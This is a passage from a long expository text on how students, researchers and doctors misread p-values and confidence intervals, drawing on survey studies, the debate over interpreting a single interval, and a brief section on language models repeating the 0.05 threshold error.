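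The 97% figure for Britain sounds worse than it is, because the share of people with at least one error depends heavily on the number of questions. Someone who answered six questions by tossing a coin would make at least one error 98% of the time, and someone with a 90% chance of getting each question right would do so 47% of the time. The British figure therefore doesn't show whether people held false beliefs or didn't know the answers.

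The answers to the separate statements show that these people were not guessing, since guessing would have led about 50% of them to accept each statement. Only 1% of the British psychologists and 10% of the German statistics teachers thought that the result had disproved the null hypothesis for certain, but 86% and 73% accepted statement 5. Most of these people firmly but wrongly believed that a p-value gives their risk of error.

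The statistics teachers' answers to statements 2 and 5 also conflict. The two statements make essentially the same claim, but 73% accepted statement 5 and only 17% accepted statement 2, so at least 56% accepted statement 5 and rejected statement 2. They may not have seen the connection, or statement 5 may have reminded them of alpha, the error rate in Neyman and Pearson's theory, which a researcher does know in advance. Statement 5 would still be incorrect, because alpha is the rate of wrong decisions when the null hypothesis is true. But a teacher who had alpha in mind made a smaller mistake than one who thinks there is a 1% chance that the treatment does nothing.

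### Students, statisticians and doctors

In 1995, Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum had 53 psychology students in Israel read a classic article that warns against misreading significance tests, then asked them what a significant result means. The students could answer that it proves the null hypothesis false, proves the alternative true, shows that the null hypothesis is improbable, shows that the alternative is probable, or none of these. Only seven students (13.2%) chose the correct answer, "none of these".

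This is a strict test. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, a significant result raises the probability of a real effect from 10% to 64%, so the alternative would be probable. But that conclusion depends on 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses being true, and does not follow from the significance test alone. A student who marked that answer may have assumed that researchers usually test sensible ideas. That assumption is reasonable, but it was not in the question, and the student had probably not noticed making it.

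Later surveys reached many more people. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the whole literature and includes two surveys by Lyu and colleagues in China. In the first, published in 2018, 99% of 362 students and researchers gave at least one wrong answer to six questions about a significant result. In the second, published in 2020, 89% of 1,479 scientists and students from many fields did. These are again shares of people with at least one error, and someone answering by coin toss would make at least one about as often as the first group did. The Chinese samples mainly show that these errors are not limited to psychologists or to Europe.

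Statisticians and epidemiologists also misread significant results. In a survey published in 2022, Lytsy and two colleagues asked 169 doctoral students, epidemiologists and statisticians in Sweden whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability of one. Only 10.7% of the medical doctoral students answered both questions correctly, compared with 12.5% of the statisticians and epidemiologists. With only two questions, it is much harder to blame a low score on one careless slip.

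Doctors read p-values to choose treatments. In a 1993 study in Britain, 19% of 397 doctors, dentists and medical students picked the right interpretation of a significant finding. In a 2018 study of 247 Australian general practitioners, 29% correctly explained what p = 0.05 meant in a comparison of two blood pressure drugs. Most described the p-value either as the probability that a claim about the drugs was true or as a simple cutoff for declaring one drug better. They gave these explanations in their own words, so the wording of a list of options can't account for them.

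Some readers also mistake statistical significance for importance. About a third of 707 American pharmacists and pharmacy students thought that statistical significance guarantees clinical significance, meaning a benefit large enough to matter to patients. In Spain, 35% of 418 academic psychologists agreed that a significant result implies an important effect. In another Spanish sample, 30% of psychologists who could name an effect size statistic agreed, compared with 54% of those who could not. Most people in these surveys avoided the error, which seems to be less common than treating a p-value as the risk of being wrong.

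### The jump at 0.05

Besides surveying people on what a p-value means, researchers have studied how belief in a finding changes with its p-value. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito asked 19 psychology researchers and graduate students how much they would believe a finding at each of 14 p-values. Belief rose as the p-value fell, which is sensible. In a later study with 85 participants, belief also dropped sharply when the p-value was just above a conventional threshold, a pattern known as the cliff effect. A 2001 study suggested that the cliff at 0.05 had been overstated, but it had only 18 participants, so its evidence is weak.

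In studies published in 2016 and 2017, Blakeley McShane and David Gal tested how more than 600 researchers who had published in leading journals interpret p-values. They described two groups of terminal cancer patients who did different writing exercises. Group A lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and Group B lived 7.5 months. McShane and Gal then asked which group lived longer on average, speaking only of these patients. The answer is Group A, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. But the researchers were much more likely to choose Group A when the description included a p-value below 0.05. When the p-value was larger, many chose an option such as "no different" or "cannot be determined".

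Lytsy and colleagues think that some of these answers are defensible. Because patients were randomly assigned to the groups, a reader might think the question is about how the exercises affected these patients, and a p-value is relevant to that. This could excuse a few respondents. But the options compare only the two averages, and one average is larger than the other whatever the reason for the difference.

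McShane and Gal's second question was about prediction. They told researchers that 52% of patients in an experiment recovered with Drug A and 44% with Drug B, and that there were no earlier studies. They then asked whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely to recover with Drug A. Again, researchers said yes much more often when the p-value was below 0.05. The answer "cannot be determined" is easier to defend here, since no experiment can determine this for certain, but a sudden change in the answers at 0.05 is harder to defend. McShane and colleagues point out that, if one starts with no information about the drugs, the probability that Drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 98.75% for a p-value of 0.025 and 96.25% for a p-value of 0.075. That difference is too small to justify prescribing Drug A in the first case and seeing no difference between the drugs in the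 second.

This formula turns a p-value into the probability of a hypothesis, which a p-value alone cannot provide. The conversion requires assuming that, before the experiment, every size of difference between the drugs was about equally plausible. It also applies only to the question of which drug is better, not whether they differ at all. The formula would give badly wrong answers in the example with 1,000 hypotheses, because 900 of the effects there were exactly zero.

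In a third question, researchers chose which drug they would advise physicians to prescribe. When the p-value was above 0.05, they were much more likely to choose Drug A here than in the question about prediction. So some people who would not say that Drug A works better would still recommend it, which suggests that misreading p-values harms decisions somewhat less than surveys of stated beliefs imply. But researchers still chose Drug A less often when the p-value was large than when it was small. Statisticians showed this gap too, though less than researchers in applied fields.

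These studies don't show exactly where the jump occurs, because the researchers saw p-values including 0.025 and 0.075 but none closer to 0.05. The evidence that the threshold causes the jump is that people paid little attention to the size of the p-value otherwise, and tended to mention significance when they explained their answers.

### Fifty-five studies and their flaws

The review by Lytsy and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most complete account of this research. They searched four databases up to August 2025, screened 6,300 references and included 55 studies from 1963 to 2024. The studies had between 18 and 1,839 participants each, and more than 15,000 in total. Participants were students, researchers, teachers and professionals such as doctors; studies of the general public were excluded. More than 4,000 people had answered some or all of the questions by Oakes or by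 Falk and Greenbaum.

The same errors appeared in every kind of group studied. Besides the inverse probability error, people often took a significant result as proof, or as a guarantee that the next study would succeed, and they had similar trouble with confidence intervals. In several studies, participants also said how sure they were of their answers. Their confidence was often a poor guide to their accuracy, and in some cases the more confident people made more errors.

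The review gives no overall error rate. Lytsy and colleagues did not pool the results because the studies differed too much in whom they asked, what they asked and how people could answer. An average of the 80% of German statistics teachers who got at least one of six statements wrong and the 71% of Australian doctors who got a single question wrong would not describe either group's performance on either test. For the same reason, they could not test whether people have improved over time. They saw no obvious decline in errors, even after the debate about unreliable research findings that intensified around 2015.

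Low or unrecorded response rates were another weakness of many surveys. Lytsy and colleagues suspect that people who like statistics are more willing to answer questions about it, which would make the true error rates higher than those measured. This is plausible, but it is a guess about people who did not answer.

Some of the survey questions were ambiguous. In one American survey, members of an educational research association rated the claim that p < 0.05 is "one indication that the results are important". A careful person could agree or disagree, depending on how much weight they gave "one indication". The question for Australian doctors gave p = 0.05 without stating a threshold, so it was unclear whether the result counted as significant.

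Some researchers who tested people's understanding of p-values marked wrong answers as correct. A 2020 survey of 440 physicians and researchers in Saudi Arabia asked what the p-value means and offered three options, none of which was right. The intended answer was the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, but that is alpha, which a researcher sets in advance, whereas the p-value is calculated from the data. In two surveys of academic psychologists, Laura Badenes-Ribera and colleagues counted it as correct that p = 0.001 allows one to conclude that the differences are "not due to chance", so a respondent who rightly disagreed would have been marked wrong. Greenland and colleagues explain that the calculation assumes that chance alone was at work, so the p-value cannot be the probability that this assumption is true.

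Such mistakes make the scores from those surveys unreliable. They also show that some of the people who wrote the questions misread p-values, even though they specialized in studying that error.

The exact percentages are therefore unreliable estimates of how many scientists misread p-values. The existence of the errors is much more certain, because it does not depend on the poor questions. According to statements 2 and 4 in Oakes's list, the test gives the probability of a hypothesis, which is false under any standard definition. Between 17% and 66% of the academics in Britain and Germany agreed with them, depending on the statement and the group. Researchers in other countries found the same mistake with differently worded questions, and Australian doctors made it in their own words. For the p-value, this evidence is enough to support the second premise of Bordt and colleagues' argument,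 which requires only that people often misread simple statistics.

The survey evidence is weaker on what happens in practice. Nearly all the surveys record answers to invented cases with nothing at stake, from people who had no colleague to ask and usually no reason to look anything up. A psychologist who ticks statement 5 may still wait for a second experiment before believing the first. The surveys measure how often people draw an invalid conclusion when asked, and the number of bad decisions that follow could be much smaller.

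### Language models

Language models learn from text that contains the same errors. In August and September 2024, McShane and colleagues put McShane and Gal's questions to twelve ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude models, asking each version of a question 100 times. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* reports that when p was 0.049, seven of the models predicted in all 100 runs that a new patient would do better with Drug A. When p was 0.051, each of the seven predicted this in at most four runs. Adding the American Statistical Association's principles to the question did not help, and Claude 3 Haiku, which had answered consistently without them, began to change its answers abruptly at 0.05 as well. OpenAI's o3-mini, a later model that reasons step by step before it answers, also changed its answers abruptly at 0.05.

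Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, but the newer tests are less specific to p-values. McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave statistics exams to 15 models, the newest of which were GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3.1 and Grok 4.3. The models answered 55% to 78% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The exams covered all of introductory statistics, with no separate score for p-values, and some questions were unanswerable because they relied on results from an earlier question that the models never saw. *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, which is closer to the surveys of people, asked six language-model systems to judge 25 false statements about statistical tests. The systems rejected most of the statements, and some made no errors when they received them one at a time, but the systems' explanations of why a statement was false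 often introduced a new fallacy.

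## What does a confidence interval say, and how do trained people read it?

Many critics of p-values advise researchers to report confidence intervals instead. The American Psychological Association's manual calls them "in general, the best reporting strategy", as Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues note in *Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2014). A confidence interval is a range of values in the same units as the thing measured, so it looks easier to read than a p-value. The 95% in a 95% confidence interval describes the method that produced the range, but many readers take it to describe the range itself.

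### Coverage

Suppose 100 patients take a drug and their blood pressure falls by 5 points on average. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points. In 95% of samples, the average lies within 1.96 standard errors, or 3.9 points, of the true effect, so an interval extending 3.9 points either side of the average contains the true effect. For this sample, the 95% confidence interval is 5 ± 3.9, or 1.1 to 8.9.

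Another 100 patients would give a different average and a different interval, while the true effect would stay the same. Coverage is the share of such intervals that contain the true value. Jerzy Neyman, who set out the theory in 1934 and 1937, required the coverage to hold whatever the true value is. If L and U are the limits that a procedure computes from the data, and θ is the unknown value, then

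P(L < θ < U) = 0.95 for every possible θ.

Only L and U are random in this formula. Once the researcher replaces them with 1.1 and 8.9, nothing random is left, and θ either lies between those two numbers or does not.

The interval can also be read as the set of values that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would not reject. Testing a true fall of 1.1 points, which is at the edge of the interval, would give a p-value of 0.05, and testing a fall of zero, which is outside it, would give 0.012. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, count this as one of two correct interpretations. They warn that a value the test does not reject may still be false or even unreasonable.

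### A rule for acting

In 1937, Neyman considered whether the parameter θ has a 95% probability of lying between the limits of a 95% confidence interval once they have been computed from a sample. He wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative". According to *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015), he recommended instead that the researcher collect the data, compute the limits L and U, and state that θ lies between them. A researcher who does this 1,000 times with valid 95% procedures can expect about 950 of the statements to be true, but may never learn which ones.

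Neyman held that when we state that the value is in the interval, we are making a decision, not expressing a belief. He wrote in 1941 that we "decide to behave as if we actually knew" this to be true. In his view, the reasoning ended when the statistician derived the procedure. He took the same view in the theory of tests he developed with Egon Pearson.

In the discussion of Neyman's 1934 paper, the statistician Arthur Bowley wondered whether the confidence was a "confidence trick", because it did not give the chance that the true value lay within the limits. Ronald Fisher pointed out that different valid procedures could give different intervals for the same data, and so contradictory conclusions. Morey and colleagues think both criticisms were accurate but missed Neyman's purpose, which was to control how often people make errors.

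### A 50% interval that is sometimes certain

A classic example shows how much a procedure's coverage can differ from how sure one should be that a particular interval contains the true value. Someone draws two numbers at random from a range 1 unit wide and centred on an unknown value θ, with every number equally likely. The interval runs from the smaller number to the larger.

Each draw has an even chance of landing below θ. Both land below it a quarter of the time, and both land above it a quarter of the time. The other half of the time, they land on opposite sides and the interval contains θ, so this is a 50% confidence interval.

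But we can learn a lot from the distance between the draws about whether the interval contains θ. No draw can be more than 0.5 from θ, so two draws on the same side of θ cannot be more than 0.5 apart. If the draws are 0.6 apart, they must be on opposite sides of θ, so the interval contains θ.

Now suppose the two draws are 0.01 apart. The smaller draw could be anywhere from 0.5 below θ to 0.49 above it, a range of length 0.99. The interval contains θ only if the smaller draw is less than 0.01 below θ, which has a chance of 0.01/0.99, or about 1%. By the same reasoning, the chance for any distance d up to 0.5 is d/(1 − d).

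| Distance between the draws | Share of intervals that contain θ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.10 | 11% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.50 or more | 100% |

These figures are consistent with the overall 50%. The draws are more than 0.5 apart in a quarter of cases, and the interval then always contains the true value. In the other three quarters, it contains the true value a third of the time on average, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5.

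The width of the interval is also misleading, because the narrowest intervals come from the least informative data. Since θ must be within 0.5 of both draws, its possible values span a length of 1 − d, where d is the distance between the draws. That length is 0.99 when the draws are 0.01 apart, but only 0.1 when they are 0.9 apart.

Morey and colleagues give the example of a submarine 10 metres long with a rescue hatch in the middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line near the hatch. Under Neyman's theory, a procedure is better if its intervals include false values less often. The best procedure by that standard gives the range between the bubbles if they are less than 5 metres apart, and otherwise gives the range of hatch locations that are still possible. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give the interval from 1 to 1.5, and so do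 bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. The interval has about a 5% chance of containing the hatch in the first case and is certain to contain it in the second, but a rescuer who sees only the interval cannot tell which case it is.

One alternative is a Bayesian interval, which starts from a prior that states how probable each value was before the data came in. If every location was equally probable, the rescuers can take the middle half of the locations that remain possible. This interval has a 50% chance of containing the hatch however far apart the bubbles are, and it is wide when the data are poor. It is worse than the other procedure by Neyman's criterion, because it includes false locations more often on average. That criterion suits someone who cares about the record over many rescues rather than rescuers who need to find one submarine.

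Morey and colleagues use the example to argue against three common beliefs. The first, which they call the "fundamental confidence fallacy", is that a particular 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The others are that a narrow interval means the true value is known precisely, and that the values inside an interval are the likely ones.

Morey and colleagues trace their objection to how intervals are interpreted back to Bowley and Fisher in 1934, and their example to earlier statisticians. Replication Index's *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), a hostile blog post, asked how likely it was that a group of psychologists would discover a fundamental flaw in that interpretation after 80 years, but they had not claimed to have discovered it.

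### Ordinary intervals

A more serious objection is that nobody uses the submarine interval. When data follow a bell curve and the researcher is estimating the mean, the usual confidence interval has the same limits as a Bayesian interval whose prior treats all values as equally probable. In that case, it is defensible to say that the blood pressure interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, though coverage alone does not justify that number.

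The 95% figure stops being defensible when some values were much more probable than others from the start. In the earlier example, 900 of the 1,000 tested effects were exactly zero, and 125 results were significant. If a researcher computes a 95% interval for each effect, about 950 of the 1,000 intervals will contain the true value. But readers are usually most interested in the 125 that exclude zero. Of these, 45 are for effects that are zero, so they all miss the true value. The other 80 are for real effects, and if those effects are equally large, about 77 of the intervals contain the true value. So only about 62% of the intervals that exclude zero contain the true value.

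Some published kinds of interval can also mislead without any selection. Morey and colleagues examine an interval for the share of variation in a measurement that group membership explains. In an invented experiment with three groups of ten people, the group averages are unusually similar, with a p-value of 0.84. The 68% interval for the share explained runs from 0 to 0.01, which looks like a precise finding of almost no effect, although 30 people are too few to support such precision. A Bayesian interval for the same data is much wider. If the averages were slightly more alike, the procedure would reject every possible value and the interval would be empty. The inventor of the method had warned that the width could mislead in such cases, but Morey and colleagues found several articles that reported intervals stuck at zero without comment.

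### Six statements about one interval

Hoekstra and colleagues modelled their survey on Oakes's six statements about p-values. In their scenario, a professor runs an experiment and reports that the 95% confidence interval for the mean ranges from 0.1 to 0.4. Participants marked six statements as true or false, and the instructions defined "false" as not following logically from the result. Hoekstra and colleagues regarded all six as false. The percentages are those who marked each one as true:

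| Statement (shortened) | First-year students | Master's students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The probability that the true mean is above 0 is at least 95% | 51 | 32 | 38 |
| 2. The probability that the true mean is 0 is below 5% | 55 | 44 | 47 |
| 3. The null hypothesis of a zero mean is likely to be wrong | 73 | 68 | 86 |
| 4. The true mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4 | 58 | 50 | 59 |
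| 5. We can be 95% confident that the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49 | 50 | 55 |
| 6. In repeated experiments, the true mean would fall between 0.1 and 0.4 in 95% of cases | 66 | 79 | 58 |

The first four statements assign probabilities to values or hypotheses, and the fifth attaches 95% confidence to one particular interval. The sixth mentions repetition, as the definition does, but wrongly treats the true mean as varying and the interval as fixed.

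Hoekstra and colleagues recruited 596 people for this survey: 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities. They discarded two researchers' questionnaires and analysed the remaining 594. Their abstract omits the master's students, which implies a total of 562, and their results section also uses that number. The 2026 review by Lytsy and colleagues gives 562 in its text and 596 in its table of studies.

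Only 11 of the 594 people (about 2%) rejected all six statements: eight first-year students, three researchers and no master's students. This result is less informative than it seems, because someone answering by coin toss would reject all six 1.6% of the time. First-year students accepted an average of 3.5 statements, master's students 3.2 and researchers 3.5, compared with the three expected from coin tosses.

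The first-year students were probably guessing, because they had not yet studied statistical inference. The researchers were more likely than the first-years to accept statement 3 and less likely to accept statement 1, so they had learned something, but they accepted as many statements in total and so made as many errors.

Experience did not seem to help among the researchers either. The correlation between their self-rated experience and the number of statements they accepted was 0.04, with a 99% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.27, so a test at the 1% level would not reject a modest correlation in either direction. Self-ratings are also a weak measure of knowledge. But very few people refused to take part, so this survey largely avoids the low response rates that weaken many of the p-value surveys.

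### Are the six statements really false?

Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, defended the respondents. They accepted that statement 4 conflicts with a strict reading of probability as long-run frequency, but argued that people may have had another common meaning in mind. On their account, "95% confident" can mean that a statement comes at random from a population of statements of which 95% are true, and that nothing else is known about its accuracy. Similarly, most people would say that a coin hidden under someone's hand has a 50% probability of being heads, even though it has already landed. Miller and Ulrich also pointed out that textbooks by respected mathematical statisticians contain sentences much like statement 5.

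Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues' reply, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015), focused on the condition that nothing else is known. A single event belongs to many groups, and each group can have a different long-run frequency. For example, the share of people who die of cancer differs between women, African Americans and African American women, so none of these figures is simply the probability that Jane, an African American woman, will die of cancer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

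Intervals have the same problem. Suppose the professor's interval comes from ten people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.21, and we then learn from a reliable source that the population standard deviation is 0.15. The sample's standard deviation is 40% too high, which makes the interval unusually wide. Among intervals from samples with this error, 99.8% contain the true mean. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore belongs both to the group of all such 95% intervals and to a smaller group with a success rate of 99.8%. When the sample's standard deviation is 30% too low, the rate is about 89%.

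The contradiction remains when Morey and colleagues replace the word "probability" with the invented word "bunky", since the interval is then both 95% bunky and 99.8% bunky. It also arises when the true spread is unknown. Whatever cutoff someone picks for width, wider intervals contain the true value more than 95% of the time and narrower ones less. This refutes the claim that a reader has no further information about a particular interval. But a reader who does not know the population's spread cannot tell how much to adjust the 95%, and may well keep it for practical purposes.

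Morey and colleagues also examined Miller and Ulrich's replacement for statement 4, which is roughly that if the sample is one of the 95% in which the average lies close enough to the true mean, then the true mean is between 0.1 and 0.4. This is correct, but "close enough" means close enough for the interval to contain the true mean, so the sentence only repeats the definition of coverage.

The answers are stronger evidence against the charitable reading. According to Morey and colleagues, a person who read the statements as Miller and Ulrich suggest would accept the first five and reject the sixth. Only 7 of the 151 master's students and researchers answered this way. The most common pattern, at 11%, was to accept all six. Some answers were also inconsistent under any meaning of probability. If the true mean has a 95% probability of being between 0.1 and 0.4, it must have at least a 95%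 probability of being above 0, so anyone who accepts statement 4 must also accept statement 1. Only 51% of those who accepted statement 4 also accepted statement 1.

### A replication with "correct" answers

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana objected instead to the design of the questionnaire. If every statement is false and people must answer all of them, someone who guesses "true" looks the same as someone who holds a false belief. They also argued that two statements do not test knowledge of confidence intervals. Statement 3 is arguably true, because a true mean is almost never exactly zero, and statement 6 tests whether people know that the true mean is fixed.

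The researchers gave the questionnaire to 313 first-year and 158 master's psychology students in Madrid, adding two statements that the researchers considered correct. The first was that the claim that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 has a 0.95 probability of being true. The second was that the data are compatible with the true mean lying in that range. Afterwards, the researchers asked the master's students which questions they would rather have left blank.

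The first-year students accepted the "correct" and "incorrect" statements about equally often, which suggests they were guessing. The master's students were somewhat more likely to accept the two correct statements. Of the 144 who stayed for the second round, 18 would have left every question blank, and only 15 stood by all their answers.

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana concluded that misreading is less widespread than Hoekstra and colleagues claimed, and that many people simply don't know what an interval is. The second conclusion is well supported, but the first is weaker, because acceptance of the false statements also rose after they removed the answers that students would have left blank. Question by question, they saw no noticeable difference between true and false statements. They suggest that knowledgeable students had found a correct meaning in the ambiguous statements, but their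 data don't show whether students did this or believed the false statements.

The first added statement is also very close to statement 4. In ordinary English, "the claim that it will rain is true with probability 0.95" means the same as "there is a 95% probability of rain". Lytsy and colleagues reject the added statement for the same reason that Hoekstra and colleagues reject statement 4. Both statements give a fixed value a probability after the interval is known.

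García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also seem to be wrong about statement 1. They argue that a knowledgeable person would probably judge it false, even when reading it as they recommend. But if there is a 95% probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, there must be at least a 95% probability that it is above 0.

### Why specialists disagree

Everyone in this dispute accepts the coverage formula, but they disagree about whether its 95% can apply to a single interval. The answer depends on what a probability is.

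Neyman used the word "probability" only for how often something happens over many repetitions. A single calculated interval involves no repetitions, so in his usage it can only contain the parameter θ or not. Bayesians also assign probabilities to single cases, because they use probability to express how strongly the available information supports a claim. They must choose a prior before they can say that θ has a 95% probability of lying in some range, and that range may differ from the confidence interval.

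García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, like Miller and Ulrich, try to keep a probability statement about a single interval without using a prior. They compare the interval to a scratch card that nobody can scratch. The card either wins or does not, but its owner can still talk about the chance of a win because the card came from a known batch. This comparison works if all the cards look alike, but an interval's width and other features of the data may show that it is more or less likely than others to contain the true value, as with the two draws. Their position is reasonable when such clues are weak and the reader has no useful prior knowledge, but it is wrong as a general rule.

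Textbook authors have also struggled with how to interpret a confidence interval. Morey and colleagues report that an early edition of a textbook by Morris DeGroot said that the unknown value lies in the interval "with confidence 0.95". The fourth edition, with Mark Schervish, dropped the sentence and warned that such a reading "is not safe in general". David Howell, who writes statistics textbooks for psychologists, admitted that he had "worried and fussed about this question" through seven editions of two books.

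Researchers also disagree about which values inside an interval are more likely. In *A Cross-Sectional Analysis of Students' Intuitions When Interpreting CIs*, Kalinowski, Lai and Cumming (2018) asked 101 students how likely different points in and around an interval were to be the true mean. They counted a bell curve as the correct answer, with likelihood highest in the middle and falling smoothly past the ends. About a third of the students chose a shape that was flat inside the interval, which the researchers counted as a misconception. But Morey and colleagues list the belief that an interval contains the likely values as one of three fallacies. The bell curve is right for an ordinary average if no value was more probable beforehand, but Morey and colleagues object to assuming this for intervals in general.

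### Repeating the experiment

Other common readings are wrong under any interpretation of probability. One is the belief that if a researcher repeats an experiment many times, about 95% of the new averages will fall inside the first experiment's 95% interval. The true figure is about 83.4%.

The reason is that both averages vary. If each has a standard error of 2 points, their difference has a standard error of √2 × 2, or about 2.8 points. The second average falls inside the first interval if they differ by less than 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points, which is only 1.96/√2 = 1.39 standard errors of the difference. A bell curve has 83.4% of its area within 1.39 standard errors of the centre, so about one repeat in six falls outside the interval, rather than one in twenty. To catch 95% of repeats, the interval would have to be 41% wider.

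The 83.4% is an average over all possible first experiments. If the first experiment's average equals the true effect, 95% of repeat averages will fall inside its interval. If the true effect lies at one end of the interval, only half will. So a researcher cannot tell from a single interval how often the averages from repeats of that experiment will fall inside it.

Geoff Cumming and colleagues found this error in a 2004 survey of 263 researchers who had published articles in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine, and named it the confidence-level misconception. Lytsy and colleagues cite the 83.4% figure when they describe this work. The mistake is smaller than many others in this field, but it can lead researchers to treat an ordinary repeat result as a sign that one of the two experiments went wrong.

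### Comparing two intervals

Belia and colleagues (2005) asked 473 published researchers from the same fields to adjust two intervals so that the difference between two averages would be statistically significant, and the researchers made systematic errors. Hoekstra, Morey and Wagenmakers (2018) add that many of them confused confidence intervals with standard error bars. The two look the same on a graph, but standard error bars usually extend only one standard error to each side, so they are about half as long as a 95% interval and have a coverage of about 68%.

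A common mistake is to think that two averages differ significantly only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. Suppose two independent averages each have a standard error of 1. Their intervals just touch when the averages are 3.92 apart, but a difference of 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 is enough for significance at the 5% level. The intervals can therefore overlap by more than a quarter of their length when the p-value is 0.05. When the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006.

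The mistake is to assume that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference. In their summary of such errors, Lytsy and colleagues instead describe the misconception as the belief that non-overlapping intervals indicate a significant difference, but that belief is correct for two independent averages like these.

### What the other surveys add

The 2026 review found about twelve studies of how people interpret confidence intervals, far fewer than on p-values. These studies had more than 5,700 participants. In two large Chinese samples, about 90% of 362 people and more than 90% of 1,479 people accepted at least one of the false statements, but the share would be even higher if people answered by tossing a coin. In American surveys of medical residents, plastic surgery residents and nursing teachers, between 12% and 46% answered questions about intervals correctly.

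Small studies with interviews give stronger evidence that wrong answers are not just guesses. Kalinowski and colleagues interviewed 24 of their students, nearly all of them psychology postgraduates, and every one held at least one misconception. Some thought that a larger sample makes an interval wider. In the survey, a quarter of the 101 students made a 95% interval shorter than an 80% interval for the same data. This is wrong because intervals must be wider to contain the true value more often.

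As with p-values, some researchers marked wrong answers as correct. In a Greek study of medical residents, the researchers counted as best the answer that there is "a 95% likelihood" that the true relative risk lies between the two limits. Hoekstra and colleagues counted a nearly identical claim, statement 4, as an error. In an American survey, only 22.9% of 707 pharmacists and pharmacy students picked the intended answer, which described the interval as the range where the true mean "is likely to reside". Lytsy and colleagues also reject that description.

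Lytsy and colleagues would like the American Statistical Association, or a similar body, to publish a statement on confidence intervals, as the association did for p-values in 2016. The dispute over the survey suggests that a statement on intervals would be harder to agree on.

### What the dispute means for the argument

Bordt and colleagues use the confidence interval as their other main example of a simple statistic that people misread. The evidence supports them, but it is weaker than the evidence on p-values if it relies on statements 4 and 5, which some specialists defend. It is better to rely on errors that nobody defends, such as expecting 95% of repeat averages to fall inside the first interval, accepting statement 6, or accepting statement 4 while rejecting statement 1. These errors were also common among trained people.

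A confidence procedure has an interpretation, because coverage is a precise version of the ordinary idea of how often a method gives a right answer. It is less clear that a single interval has one. But readers of an article see only one interval, and want to know where the true value probably is. Morey and colleagues ask how one should interpret such an interval and answer that "one does not", unless some other theory justifies an interpretation.

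If they are right, the finished interval is a simple statistic without an interpretation. It would then no longer show that people misread even statistics that have one, and that part of the argument would rest mainly on the p-value. But it would give some support to the premise, which Bordt and colleagues leave implicit, that people are at least as likely to misread a statistic that is more complex and has no interpretation. On average, Oakes's psychologists accepted 2.5 of six false statements about a p-value, and the Dutch researchers accepted 3.5 of six about an interval. The difference fits this premise, but it is very weak evidence because the two studies used different statements and took place in different countries and decades.

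The dispute is also a problem for the expert standard of clarity, under which a statistic has an interpretation if its meaning is clear to people who know the definition. A computed interval should then be an easy case, because everyone in the dispute knows the definition, but they still disagree about what follows from it. As with the hazard ratio, they disagree much less once someone states the question. They agree on how often the procedure succeeds, and most agree that calculating how probable a value is, given these particular data, requires an assumption about how probable it was before the data were collected.

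Counting misreadings requires knowing which readings are right. Confidence intervals have had an exact definition since the 1930s, yet researchers still mark the same answer correct in one survey and wrong in another. For a newer statistic with no agreed meaning, researchers would have to choose an interpretation before running a survey, and the error rate they found would depend on that choice.

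## Why are statistics with a correct definition still misread, and what reduces the errors?

The p-value has had a correct definition for about a century, and the confidence interval for about ninety years. Psychologists and statisticians have proposed several explanations for why people still misread them, and each suggests a different remedy. Better textbooks should help if readers learn the errors from textbooks, but may do little if readers go wrong because they badly want an answer they can't get from the number.

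### The question readers want answered

In his 1994 article *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen blamed wishful thinking for misreadings of significance tests. He thought researchers want to know the probability of the null hypothesis so much that, "out of desperation", they believe a test provides it.

If Cohen is right, we would expect people to mistake the p-value for something more useful, such as the probability of a hypothesis, and they usually do. Most surveys listed such errors as answer options, which weakens this evidence, but many of the Australian doctors made the same mistake in their own words.

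Ruma Falk and Charles Greenbaum, in *Significance Tests Die Hard* (1995), argued that the p-value seems to give researchers the answer they want mainly because a significance test resembles a proof by contradiction. To prove that √2 is not a fraction, a mathematician assumes that it is one, in lowest terms. The top and bottom must then both be even, which is impossible for a fraction in lowest terms, so the assumption is false. A significance test also starts by assuming the opposite of what the researcher hopes to show, but it ends with a result that is only improbable under that assumption, not impossible.

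Cohen borrowed an example to show why this difference matters. The following argument is valid:

- If a person is a Martian, that person is not a member of Congress.
- This person is a member of Congress.
- Therefore, this person is not a Martian.

With "probably" added, the same form leads from true premises to an absurd conclusion:

- If a person is an American, that person is probably not a member of Congress.
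- This person is a member of Congress.
- Therefore, this person is probably not an American.

Congress has 535 members and the United States has about 340 million people, so a randomly chosen American has less than a two in a million chance of being a member. If we treated that probability as a p-value, a person's membership in Congress would count as overwhelming evidence that the person is not American. The argument fails because it ignores that membership is even less probable for people who are not American, since they cannot sit in Congress.

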